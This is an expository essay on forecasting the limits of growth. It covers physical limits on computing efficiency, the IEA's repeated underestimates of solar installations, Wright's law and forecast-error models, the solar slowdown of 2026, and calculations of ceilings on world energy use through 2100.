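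Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, even in a reversible computer. A physical system with energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, however it divides the work among its parts. Lloyd's figure uses E = mc² for one kilogram. A computer running at this limit would have to turn its entire mass into energy, and removing its errors alone could take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun. For ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10^40 operations a second. If each of those operations erased a bit, Landauer's bound implies that the computer would give off more than a hundred times as much heat as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Heat would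 therefore stop an ordinary computer long before it approached either of Lloyd's figures.

The limit for present chip technology is much closer. Ho and colleagues assumed that chips keep discarding the energy of every switch, and added the energy of the transistors to that of the wires between them:

E = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

Q is the energy per transistor switch, N the number of switches in an operation, C the capacitance of the wire per metre, L the length of wire per switch and V the voltage. Each has an uncertain minimum. The paper puts the minimum for Q at 10 to 350 times Landauer's bound, because a transistor that switched with less energy would make too many errors. It puts the minimum for V at 0.1 volts. Transistors can in theory work at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off.

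They drew values at random from these ranges many times. The typical result was a chip 207 times as efficient as the H100, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. Reaching that efficiency would take 7.7 more doublings, with a range of 5.4 to 10. At 2.7 years per doubling from 2022, chips would reach the limit in about 2043, with a range of 2037 to 2049.

| Limit | Room above the H100 | Doublings | Years at the recent pace |
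|---|---|---|---|
| Present chip technology | 207-fold | 7.7 | 21 |
| Landauer's bound, without reversible computing | 500,000-fold | 19 | 51 |
| Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter | 10^25-fold | 83 | 170 |
| Lloyd's ultimate limit | 5 × 10^35-fold | 119 | 240 |

The top two rows concern operations per joule. The bottom two concern operations per second per kilogram and assume a one-kilogram processor and a doubling every two years. Lloyd's limits matter to forecasts that cover a century or more, such as Kurzweil's, but are almost irrelevant to forecasts of the next twenty years.

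The 207-fold limit is much more useful for planning, although it is not a law of nature. It does not account for reversible computing, optical connections, analogue circuits or chips that compute inside their memory, and any of these might take over as present technology approaches the limit. A forecaster who expects efficiency to keep doubling past the 2040s needs evidence that at least one of them will work at scale and at a reasonable price.

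Ho and colleagues also show when energy would begin to limit how far the price of computing can fall. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity, so cheaper hardware could still greatly reduce the cost of computing. But if the price of hardware fell tenfold while energy efficiency stayed the same, electricity would make up half the cost, and further cuts in hardware prices could at most halve the total.

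## Solar power: forecasts that assumed limits too early

For about two decades, the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA) expected yearly installations of solar panels to level off, but installations rose more than tenfold in the ten years to 2025. Governments and investors use the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* for planning, so the mistake mattered beyond forecasting. The agency was right to look for limits, and some of those it named are now slowing the industry. But it expected them far too early, and it treated some of its own assumptions as limits.

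### Two decades of flat projections

In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts) of solar capacity, measured by the panels' output in full sunshine. The International Energy Agency expected 244 GW by 2030, but the world passed that figure in 2016, according to The Economist's *What makes solar energy revolutionary is the rate of growth* (2024). Greenpeace's forecast of 921 GW for 2030 seemed wildly optimistic, but capacity had already reached 1,419 GW in 2023.

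The IEA's projections of yearly solar installations went wrong in the same way each time. Much of the evidence comes from the agency's critics. Greenpeace published Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), and the Energy Watch Group derived yearly figures from the IEA's five-year totals. ScienceAlert and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) describe later outlooks.

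| IEA projection | Yearly installations it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outlooks of 2002 to 2010 | 1 to 5 GW in 2015 | About 50 GW in 2015 |
| 2015 outlook | Below the 2013 level until at least 2035 | Above that level every year since |
| Early 2016 | 50 GW in 2016, declining from 2017 | 76 GW in 2016 and 97 GW in 2017 |
| 2018 outlook | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 | Over 600 GW in 2025 |
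| 2022 outlook, net-zero scenario | A peak of 657 GW in 2040 | Over 600 GW in 2025 |

The last row shows what the IEA thought the world would need to eliminate net carbon emissions by 2050, not a cautious baseline. Researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, found no higher yearly figure in any outlook from 1993 to 2022.

The IEA calls these projections scenarios, which work out what follows from stated policies. Von Foerster made a similar distinction between a projection and a forecast. This distinction is a fair defence of one outlook, but a weak defence of a series that was too low for so long. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) found that the agency had projected growth of 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, while the actual average was 38%. Over ten years, growth of 38% a year multiplies capacity by 25, while growth at half that rate multiplies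 it by less than six.

Earlier forecasts had been too high. In 1990 the US Energy Information Administration expected solar to supply almost 0.7% of American electricity by 2010, but the actual share was a tenth of that. By 2015 the agency had become too cautious. It expected solar to reach 1.1% by 2040, and the country passed that share in 2016. The Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* describes both errors.

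In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, a commentary on its 2018 outlook, the IEA also considered a simple extrapolation and rejected it. The agency calculated that if yearly installations kept growing by 27% from 97 GW in 2017, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. The same curve gives about 656 GW for 2025, close to the agency's latest count of 634 GW. The agreement is partly luck, because the curve was about 40% too high for 2020, when the world installed roughly 140 GW, and a surge in installations in 2023 made up the difference. For 2026 the curve gives 834 GW, about 50% more than the IEA now expects. It was still a far better guide to the early 2020s than a flat line at 90 or 100 GW.

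### Calculated limits and supposed ones

One of the commentary's reasons for expecting a slowdown was that governments would not pay for faster growth. The agency added up the policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India and found that they required only about 70 GW a year. The sum was correct, but it included only what governments had promised so far, and they kept promising more. China raised its target for 2020 from 1.8 GW in 2008 to 105 GW in 2016. Developers also came to need less help. *'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021) reported that by 2021 more Chinese projects were going ahead without subsidies than the agency had expected.

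The agency also pointed to onshore wind, where installations had fallen from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017 even though costs were falling. This showed that lower costs do not guarantee growth, but it was little help in predicting how long a slump would last. The world added about 160 GW of wind power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

The cost assumptions distorted the forecasts more because the model reinforced them. Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion* explains that the IEA started from high costs, so its model projected new solar only where policy required it. The model included the fall in manufacturers' costs as they gain experience, but it projected so little construction that costs stayed high, which in turn kept projected construction low.

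The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey noticed that the projections were internally inconsistent. His *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* points out that costs had fallen by 20% to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 500 GW of panels at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would multiply the total by five, which is 2.3 doublings, and would cut costs by another 40% to 49%. The projections therefore implied that people would buy no more solar per year despite this fall in cost.

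Solar installations could still stop growing if the electricity lost value as fast as the panels got cheaper. The IEA tested this by simulating supply, demand and prices hour by hour in four large markets. In the simulation for India, new solar plants became cheaper than new coal plants by 2025. But as solar's share passed 10% in 2030, daytime electricity lost value, and solar then became less competitive even though its costs kept falling. This was much better evidence of a limit than the sum of policy goals, although it depended on assumptions about batteries and demand. It also placed the problem more than a decade away, so it did not justify forecasting that global installations would stop growing at once.

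Koomey suspected that the model also contained arbitrary caps on solar's share. He had no direct evidence that the IEA's model did, but he and his colleagues had found three layers of such caps on wind power in an American government model. Those caps limited wind power even under high carbon taxes.

### Wright's law and its rival

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found the same pattern in many products. If x is cumulative production and C₀ is the cost when x equals x₀, then

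C = C₀·(x/x₀)^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Creutzig gives a 23% fall per doubling for solar panels, which makes b about 0.38. If panels cost $1.00 per watt when the world has made 100 GW of them, they will cost $0.77 at 200 GW, $0.59 at 400 GW and $0.46 at 800 GW. The first of these doublings takes 100 GW of new panels and the third takes 400 GW.

The rival formula generalises Moore's law and says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much anyone produces. The two look very different until production grows exponentially. If x = x₀·e^(gt), Wright's law becomes

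C = C₀·e^(−bgt)

which is a fixed yearly decline. With production growing by 27% a year and a 23% fall per doubling, cost falls by about 8.6% every year. A forecaster who sees only that history cannot tell whether experience or the passage of time made panels cheaper. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) makes the same general point, that the two laws are not necessarily incompatible.

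Wright's law and a fixed annual decline predict different costs when production growth speeds up or slows down. The world had about 2,800 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2025. If it now installed a steady 600 GW a year, the total would double in 4.7 years and again in another 9.3. Over those 14 years, Wright's law predicts a 41% fall in cost, while a fixed decline of 8.6% a year gives a 72% fall. A few years of flat installations would therefore test the two laws better than the decades of growth that came before.

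Wright's law can also help to explain the growth itself. Suppose that each 1% fall in cost raises yearly sales by ε%. Sales are then proportional to C^(−ε), and since sales are what add to cumulative production,

dx/dt = c·x^(bε)

This is the general growth law again, with p = bε. With b at 0.38, growth is exponential only if ε is about 2.65, meaning that a 1% fall in cost raises sales by about 2.65%. If buyers respond less strongly, growth continues but its percentage rate falls. The equation is a simplification, because subsidies and new markets can also raise sales, but it shows how growth can slow even while panels keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

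Solar costs have fallen faster than the usual figures for Wright's law suggest. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) found that the cost of installing large solar plants fell by 88% between 2010 and 2025, with costs falling for the fifteenth year in a row (Kizhakedath, 2026, *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*). Capacity rose about 60-fold on IRENA's count, or nearly six doublings, so costs fell by about 30% per doubling. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess future capacity. Even with the right guess, assuming a 23% fall per doubling would have predicted a total fall of 79% and a final cost about 75% too high.

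### Forecasting data that has already happened

Researchers can test such formulas by fitting each one to the earlier part of a record and comparing its forecasts with the later part. Béla Nagy and colleagues did this in 2013 for the costs of 62 technologies, using each year in a record as a starting point. The records covered 10 to 39 years and the earliest began in 1930, according to Resilience's *The Solar Transition*. Among the formulas Nagy's team tried, Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and the fixed yearly decline was nearly as accurate.

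Nagy's team measured error as the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. According to the summary repeated in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), the square root of that gap grew by about 2.5% a year, so the gap itself widens by more with each further year ahead.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a more usable answer. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. In the simplest version, where the shocks are independent, an analyst estimates the drift from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then

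σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a shock. The first term is the accumulation of future shocks. The second arises because the analyst has misjudged the drift slightly and repeats that mistake every year. The typical error therefore grows with the square root of the horizon at first and in proportion to it later.

For example, suppose σ is 15%. With five years of data, about two-thirds of ten-year forecasts should be within a factor of 2.3 of the actual cost, and about two-thirds of twenty-year forecasts within a factor of 4.5. With thirty years of data, these factors shrink to 1.7 and 2.4. In a test on 53 technologies, the errors of forecasts made from past data fitted the predicted distribution well. The full model also allows successive shocks to resemble each other, which widens the range.

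By this formula, a long decline in cost is unlikely to stop suddenly. If a technology's cost has fallen by 10% a year for thirty years, again with shocks of 15%, the simple model gives only about a 3% chance that it will be no cheaper in ten years.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later compared the two laws and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, with Wright's law only slightly more accurate. We would expect this if production had mostly grown exponentially.

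In 2022, Rupert Way and colleagues used these methods, which had passed tests on more than 50 technologies, to forecast the costs of a whole energy system. When production grows steadily, errors in their version of Wright's law grow with the forecast horizon as in the formula above. Way and colleagues also collected 2,905 projections of solar costs from the large economic models that climate researchers use. The projected decline between 2010 and 2020 averaged 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Tsai and colleagues describe a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which forecasts by experts and by statistical extrapolation both showed slower declines than occurred.

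These tests provide little evidence about unlimited growth. The longest records in Nagy's data cover 39 years, so they cannot reveal a limit that takes a century to appear. The data also favor successful technologies, because people seldom keep decades of cost data on products that failed. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no significant improvement. Their results help us estimate how far a well-established trend tends to stray, but are much less useful for estimating how often a new technology establishes one.

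The tests are also mostly about cost, and a falling cost is not the same as growing use. In principle, a cost could fall by a fixed percentage forever without reaching zero, but land, glass and labour probably set a floor well above zero. Nobody knows where that floor is. Creutzig's team found that it was a crucial assumption in their own model. Solar supplied 30% of the world's electricity by 2050 with a high floor and up to 50% with a low one.

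### What limits solar power in 2026

Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 GW of new solar capacity in 2026, down 14% from 634 GW in 2025, which would be the first decline in over a decade. The industry association SolarPower Europe counts 664 GW for 2025 but also expects a decline in 2026. Totals differ between organisations partly because some count the direct-current rating of the panels and others count the smaller amount of power that a plant can deliver to the grid.

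The growth rate had already dropped sharply, as world population's growth rate did before the total departed from its earlier trend. Yearly installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to SolarPower Europe figures reported in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*.

This time some forecasters had been too optimistic. In early 2025 the research company BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of new solar in 2026. It later cut this to 649 GW and then to 584 GW, as reported in pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). By the end of November its forecast was 556 GW, with installations in China falling from 383 GW to 243 GW, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). On these figures, installations in the rest of the world still rise by about 15%.

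In June 2025 China stopped guaranteeing new solar plants a fixed price and made them compete in auctions. Developers rushed to finish projects before the change, so part of the 2026 decline is due to projects being built a year early. But the reform also exposed developers to the market price of their electricity, which is low when the sun shines.

Over a year, the world's solar panels produce about an eighth of what they would in constant full sunshine. Around noon on a clear day, most of the panels in a region may produce three-quarters of their full-sunshine output, which is six times their average. A region that gets a sixth of its yearly electricity from solar can therefore meet its entire average demand from solar at such an hour. Unless the region can store or export the surplus, more panels only add unneeded electricity at noon and produce nothing after dark. Owners of solar plants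 then earn less per unit of electricity, and grid operators sometimes have to switch the plants off.

Solar supplied about 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, but some regions are well past that share. Solarserver's *IEA* (2026) reports that negative wholesale prices, at which producers pay others to take their electricity, are becoming more common. Kumar's *Global Solar Additions Set for First Decline in 2026* cites an S&P Global analysis that found prices in long-term solar contracts in Spain and Germany well below what is needed to cover costs. China turned away enough clean electricity in the first half of 2026 to power Mexico for a year. In an interview in Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity* (2026), the head of IRENA blamed the global slowdown mainly on grids that cannot carry what new plants produce.

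Cheaper panels do little to relieve these constraints. Batteries can store midday electricity for the evening, and new power lines can carry it to places that need it. Creutzig expected in 2017 that storage costs would come to matter more than panel costs. Current panel prices may also be a poor guide to future costs. The IEA estimates that more than 90% of Chinese solar component manufacturers are losing money (Infobae, *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031*, 2026), so some of the recent price cuts came from overcapacity rather than learning.

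The IEA expects growth to resume in 2027 but puts installations in 2030 at only 632 GW, about the same as in 2025. BloombergNEF expects 658 GW, and in June SolarPower Europe forecast 864 GW. The IEA has a poor record with nearly flat forecasts, but this one has better support than the old ones because low prices and unused electricity now appear in market data and not only in simulations. Even if installations stayed flat, total capacity would still grow steadily, by 600 GW a year from a base of about 2,800 GW.

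Total electricity demand also limits solar's growth. Solar generation rose by about 27% in 2025, while the IEA expects electricity demand to grow by less than 4% a year. If both rates continued, solar generation would equal world electricity demand in about 12 years, so its percentage growth has to fall before then unless electricity replaces fuels in transport, heating and industry. The LUT researchers expect that replacement, and they have modelled a fully renewable world with 63,400 GW of panels. That is about 23 times the capacity at the end of 2025, or only four and a half more doublings, and the panels would use a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

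## Energy use: how to calculate a ceiling and put it into a forecast

Total electricity demand limits solar power, and something must also limit total demand. For energy as a whole, physics gives an unusually clear upper bound. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. In 2011 Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, calculated how soon steady growth would reach this bound and several others. His dates are too distant for most planning, though much closer than many people would guess. The same arithmetic works for any growing quantity if we can estimate its ceiling.

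### From 20 terawatts to the output of the Sun

Murphy published the calculation on his blog, Do the Math. American energy use had grown by 2.9% a year since 1650, but he used 2.3% because a quantity growing at that rate rises tenfold every century.

People now use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts). The Earth absorbs about 123,000 TW of sunlight, which is roughly 6,100 times as much, or 3.8 factors of ten. If energy use grew tenfold every century, it would equal all the absorbed sunlight in about 380 years and the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10^14 TW, in about 1,330 years. After another 1,100 years, it would equal the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy. This last step is impossible with any technology, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

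Murphy calculated the limit of the Earth's sunlight in stages. Panels that convert 20% of sunlight would produce about 7,000 TW if they covered all the land on Earth. Perfect panels would produce five times as much, which allows 70 more years of growth. Covering the oceans as well adds 55 years, and capturing the 30% of sunlight that the Earth reflects adds only 16. To collect the Sun's whole output, people would have to surround it with panels. A shell 4 millimetres thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would use as much material as the Earth contains.

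The starting figure matters just as little. Murphy's 2011 calculation started from 12 TW, which was too low even then, but starting from 20 TW makes every date only 22 years earlier.

### Why a perfect energy source would not remove the limit

Even if nuclear fusion made energy unlimited and clean, almost all of that energy would still turn into heat when people used it. A car's motion ends up warming the air, the brakes and the tyres, and a computer warms the room. The exceptions, such as light beamed into space and the energy stored in a building by lifting its materials, are tiny.

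The Earth's temperature settles where the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

absorbed sunlight + heat from human energy use = A·σ·T⁴

A is the Earth's surface area, σ is a physical constant, and T is the temperature, in kelvin, at which the planet radiates. With sunlight alone, T is 255 kelvin. Greenhouse gases keep the surface about 33 degrees warmer, at around 15°C. If human energy use equalled the absorbed sunlight, the left side would double, T would rise by 19%, and the surface would reach about 63°C. By the same equation, the surface would reach the boiling point of water after about 410 years of 2.3% annual growth. Waste heat would warm the planet by one degree after 200 years, when energy use reached about 1,900 TW.

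Solar panels on the ground largely avoid this problem because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but the supply of sunlight then sets the ceiling. Panels in orbit that beamed their power down would heat the planet just as fusion would. A power plant on Earth that matched the Sun's output would heat the surface to about 60,000 degrees, because the Earth has far less surface area than the Sun to radiate heat from. Moving most energy use off the planet would let growth continue for about nine centuries longer, until energy use reached the Sun's output.

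Waste heat is a minor problem today. It amounts to about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with a current energy imbalance of about 1 watt per square metre from climate change. If waste heat grew by 2.3% a year, it would take 140 years to reach that level.

The New Atlantis' *Must Growth Doom the Planet?* fairly objects that the impossibility of endless growth on a finite planet is a tautology, which tells us little about how growth will develop. Murphy's calculation is more specific because it adds dates. It shows that a forecast of 2.3% growth on Earth contradicts known physics if it covers 500 years, but not if it covers 50. Murphy wrote that he would enjoy shredding the calculation if it were meant as a prediction, since energy use will probably grow more slowly once population stops growing.

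### Economic growth for 8,200 years

Holden Karnofsky makes a similar calculation for the economy in *This Can't Go On*. At 2% a year, output doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its current size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling far faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

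This conclusion barely depends on how many atoms there are. If Karnofsky's count were too low by a factor of a thousand, growth could last about 350 years longer. The growth rate matters far more. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20. Karnofsky concludes that growth at today's rate must be a temporary phase. He allows that it could slow down, speed up before it hits a limit, or end in a catastrophe.

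Karnofsky reports in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that his readers disagreed about the argument. Some found 8,200 years of growth obviously impossible, while others asked why creativity could not keep improving people's lives without using more material.

### Can output grow without more energy?

Many economists give the second answer. Output measures value, and people pay for counselling, art and better software that take little extra energy to provide. If energy use stopped growing, output could still grow as fast as the energy needed per dollar of output fell:

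growth of output = growth of energy use + yearly fall in energy per dollar

Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (*Nature Physics*, 2022) fits a 1.1% annual fall in energy use per unit of output to world data. Energy use grew by roughly 2% a year and output by about 3%, so most of the growth in output still came with growth in energy use. The IEA's figures show faster falls, of about 2% a year in the 2010s and about 1.3% since 2019.

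The United States uses about as much energy as it did in 2000, although its economy is more than 60% larger. Part of the difference is due to imports, because the energy used to make a washing machine in China counts as China's even if an American buys it. Murphy cites a study that found this effect to be large in Switzerland. A rich country can evidently grow for a quarter of a century without using more energy, but the world as a whole has not yet done so.

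Murphy expects the energy savings to run out. Electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient. LED lamps are ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs, and the theoretical maximum for white light is only about three times the efficiency of LEDs. These limits apply to the energy needed for a particular service, such as lighting a room, but not to how much people will pay for a better film.

Murphy's main argument therefore concerns prices. If the supply of food, energy and materials stopped growing when these goods made up half of the economy, and output still grew tenfold each century, their share would fall to 5% after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred. Eventually one person could afford to buy the world's entire food supply and raise the price. Murphy finds it absurd that things everyone needs, in limited supply, would become almost free. He expects their share to settle at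 some minimum, after which the rest of the economy cannot grow either. If that minimum is a quarter, output can double only once after physical growth stops, which takes 30 years at 2.3% a year.

The argument depends on whether the fixed supply is scarce. Air is vital and its supply is fixed, but it is free because there is more of it than anyone wants to breathe. Land in the centre of a large city is also in fixed supply, and its price rises as the people around it get richer. Energy could be more like air if population stops growing and people have all the heating and travel they want. If rich people keep finding new uses for energy, it will be more like city land, and Murphy's minimum share is plausible.

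How long growth lasts matters more than either analogy. With energy use held at today's level, growth of 2% a year for a century requires energy per dollar to fall by about 2% a year, as it did in the 2010s. After a thousand years of such growth, what a dollar buys today would have to be produced with about 0.014 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a one-gram weight by 1.4 metres. It's hard to see how so little energy could produce a meal, and we have no data on whether people would keep valuing other things enough to make up the difference. The economists' reply is therefore good enough for forecasts of this century, but it gives little support to a claim of endless growth.

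### *The Limits to Growth* and its critics

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues, put several limits into one computer model, which linked population, food, industrial output, non-renewable resources and pollution. In most runs, population and industry grew past what the planet could support and then collapsed before 2100, often around the middle of the century. They collapsed because pollution and depletion take decades to do their full damage, and growth continues in the meantime.

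Doubling the assumed resources did surprisingly little to help. If a stock of some mineral would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at rate r, it lasts only

ln(1 + r·S)/r

years. The book gave the example of chromium, whose known reserves would last 420 years at a constant rate of use. With use growing by 2.6% a year, they would last 95 years, and five times the reserves would last 154.

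Economists such as William Nordhaus and Robert Solow objected that the model left out prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and switch to substitutes. The formula for chromium leaves out these responses. *The Limits to Growth* did test generous assumptions about resources, recycling and pollution control, and growth still reversed. But the limit on each improvement was an input to the model, so the runs could not show whether substitution would continue.

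Later comparisons seem to favour the book. Do the Math's *Discovering Limits to Growth* reports that the book's projections of population and carbon dioxide levels agreed remarkably well with the actual figures thirty years after publication. Murphy wrote in 2022 that events had not departed significantly from the model runs that end in collapse, and had ruled out the book's best case, in which growth stops early and gently.

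This is weak evidence of a coming collapse. In the runs that end badly, population and industry keep growing until the first decades of this century, as they would if no collapse were coming. Data up to 2000 or 2010 are therefore about equally probable whether or not one is coming (a likelihood ratio close to 1). World population also followed von Foerster's curve for more than thirty years before departing from it. The book forecast several quantities well, but its main claim is still mostly untested.

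### The time to a ceiling

To calculate how long growth can last, a forecaster needs the present level x, the ceiling K and the growth rate r. An exponential reaches the ceiling when x·e^(rT) = K, which gives

T = ln(K/x)/r

The forecaster first has to say which quantity is growing. "Energy use" could mean electricity, all energy released on Earth, or energy that people use anywhere in the solar system, and each has a different ceiling. The forecaster then lists the limits from the nearest to the hardest and calculates T for each. The table does this for the world's total energy use, starting from 20 TW, with one column for Murphy's rate and one for 1.5% a year, which is closer to recent growth.

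| Limit | Level (TW) | Years at 2.3% | Years at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have all the energy they want | 60 | 48 | 73 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 1°C | 1,900 | 200 | 300 |
| Solar panels cover all land | 7,000 | 250 | 390 |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | 123,000 | 380 | 580 |
| The Earth's surface reaches 100°C | 264,000 | 410 | 630 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 | 1,330 | 2,040 |

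The first row is a rough estimate of demand rather than a physical limit. Europeans use an average of about 4 kilowatts each and Americans about 9. At the UN's projected population peak of 10.3 billion, the world would use about 41 TW if everyone used energy at today's European rate and about 93 TW at the American rate. The 60 TW figure lies between the two.

Growth normally slows before it reaches a ceiling. If growth follows a logistic curve whose ceiling is many times the present level, the quantity will reach almost exactly half the ceiling after time T. An exponential forecast for that date will therefore be too high by a factor of two.

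Because the formula contains the logarithm of K, it makes sense to express uncertainty about the ceiling as a factor. A forecaster might say that people would accept waste heat of between 600 and 6,000 TW, most likely around 1,900. A tenfold error in the ceiling changes T by ln(10)/r, which is 3.3 doubling times at any growth rate. That is a century for energy use growing at 2.3% a year, but only 20 months for something that doubles every six months, so for fast growth even a very rough estimate of the ceiling gives a fairly precise date.

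Doubt about the growth rate works differently, because T is inversely proportional to r. If the two doubts are independent and not too large, they combine roughly as

(error in T / T)² ≈ (error in ln K / ln(K/x))² + (error in r / r)²

When a ceiling is far above current use, ln(K/x) is large, so uncertainty about the growth rate matters more relative to uncertainty about the ceiling. For example, we can use the waste heat limit of 1,900 TW, uncertain by a factor of three either way, and a growth rate of 1.5% a year, uncertain by a factor of 1.5. If we treat both as 90% ranges, uncertainty about the ceiling alone gives a range of about 230 to 380 years to reach it, and uncertainty about the growth rate alone gives about 200 to 460. Together they give about 190 to 490.

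### Reading the ceiling from the curve

Often nobody can calculate the ceiling, so forecasters fit a logistic curve and take the ceiling from the fit. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis tested this method with some 35,000 fits to simulated data. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling was off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence.

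That result is useful, but few people need a forecast of the ceiling once growth is halfway there. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, some researchers think no estimate made before the midpoint is trustworthy. Fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) recommends making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even with this correction, Modis's forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, although he noted that this was within the expected error.

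Debecker and Modis also generated their data from logistic curves, so their margins leave out the chance that the real process follows some other curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this matters with the example of a process that grows at a constant percentage rate until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Until then, even perfect measurements could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Sales of a new product can behave like this if the enthusiasts who buy it first differ from everyone else. Forecasters can then learn from early sales how fast enthusiasts buy, but very little about how many other people will buy.

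Sandberg and colleagues also found that when a growth curve is fitted early, the estimated midpoint tends to fall near the present and the estimated ceiling near twice the current level. In July 2020 one team forecast that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people worldwide. By September 2021 the count was more than ten times that. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth slows sharply from early on.

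An independent estimate of the ceiling helps because forecasters then need the data only to find the growth rate and timing, which early measurements reveal much better than the ceiling. For example, the size of the population is a ceiling on how many people a disease can infect. But the estimate must be of the limit that will actually stop growth. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, and in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970. But he also expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and it is still rising.

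In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, Modis (2024) fitted a logistic curve to world energy use up to 2018. He estimated that energy use had completed 70% of the curve, and he gave the ceiling a margin of error of 14% either way. In 2023 the world used the equivalent of about 14,800 million tonnes of oil, which was roughly 4% above his curve and at or just beyond the edge of his 90% range. The error is modest, but it appeared within six years.

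His forecasts for parts of the energy system were much worse. He expected American oil production to fall to 2,900 million barrels in 2025, but it was about 5,000 million. Most of that oil came from fracking, and he had data for only 30% of the fracking curve. He also expected renewables other than hydropower to supply the equivalent of 229 million tonnes of oil in 2025. Wind and solar supplied about twice that, even counting only the electricity they produced.

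Modis also describes a failed forecast from 1977, when the physicist Cesare Marchetti fitted logistic curves to the market shares of the world's main fuels. The curves matched more than a century of data, and Marchetti expected gas to replace oil as oil had replaced coal. But the shares of coal and gas had begun to deviate from their curves in the mid-1960s. Supporters said for years that the deviations would soon disappear, and some published the unchanged model as late as 2002. By 2017 coal's share was far above the forecast.

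### A forecast for 2100

If the growth rate (r) falls, the forecast should put the distant ceilings later, because the time to reach them (T) is inversely proportional to r. It should also give more probability to a nearer constraint. World energy use grew by 2% to 3% a year for most of the past century, but according to the IEA, it grew by only 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2023. Waste heat cannot have caused this slowdown, since energy use is only about a hundredth of the level that would warm the Earth by 1°C.

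If the slowdown follows a logistic curve, we can calculate the ceiling from it. The growth rate g falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling used, so

K = x/(1 − g/r₀)

where r₀ is the early growth rate. If r₀ is 2.3%, recent growth of 1.3% puts the ceiling at about 46 TW. But the IEA reports growth of 2.2% for 2024, which would put it at about 460 TW. One unusual year changes the answer tenfold, so the slowdown alone is a poor guide to the ceiling.

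The estimate of 60 TW from population and energy use per person does not depend on the growth rate. Suppose a forecaster gives this ceiling a 90% range of 30 to 120 TW and puts the present growth rate at 1.5%, with a range of 1% to 2.25%. At constant growth, energy use would reach the ceiling in about 70 years, with a range of 25 to 140. Because the ceiling is so near, uncertainty about its level now matters more than uncertainty about the growth rate.

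With a ceiling of 60 TW, the world has already used a third of it. On a logistic curve, growth of 1.5% today then implies an early rate of 2.25%, close to the 2.3% that Murphy chose to represent the past century. The ceiling and the slowdown therefore agree, although the agreement could be partly luck. Energy use t years from now is

K/(1 + (K/x − 1)·e^(−r₀·t))

which gives about 44 TW in 2100. Allowing for both ranges, the forecast is about 30 to 60 TW. Simply extending growth of 1.5% gives 61 TW, at the top of the range, and extending Murphy's 2.3% gives 110.

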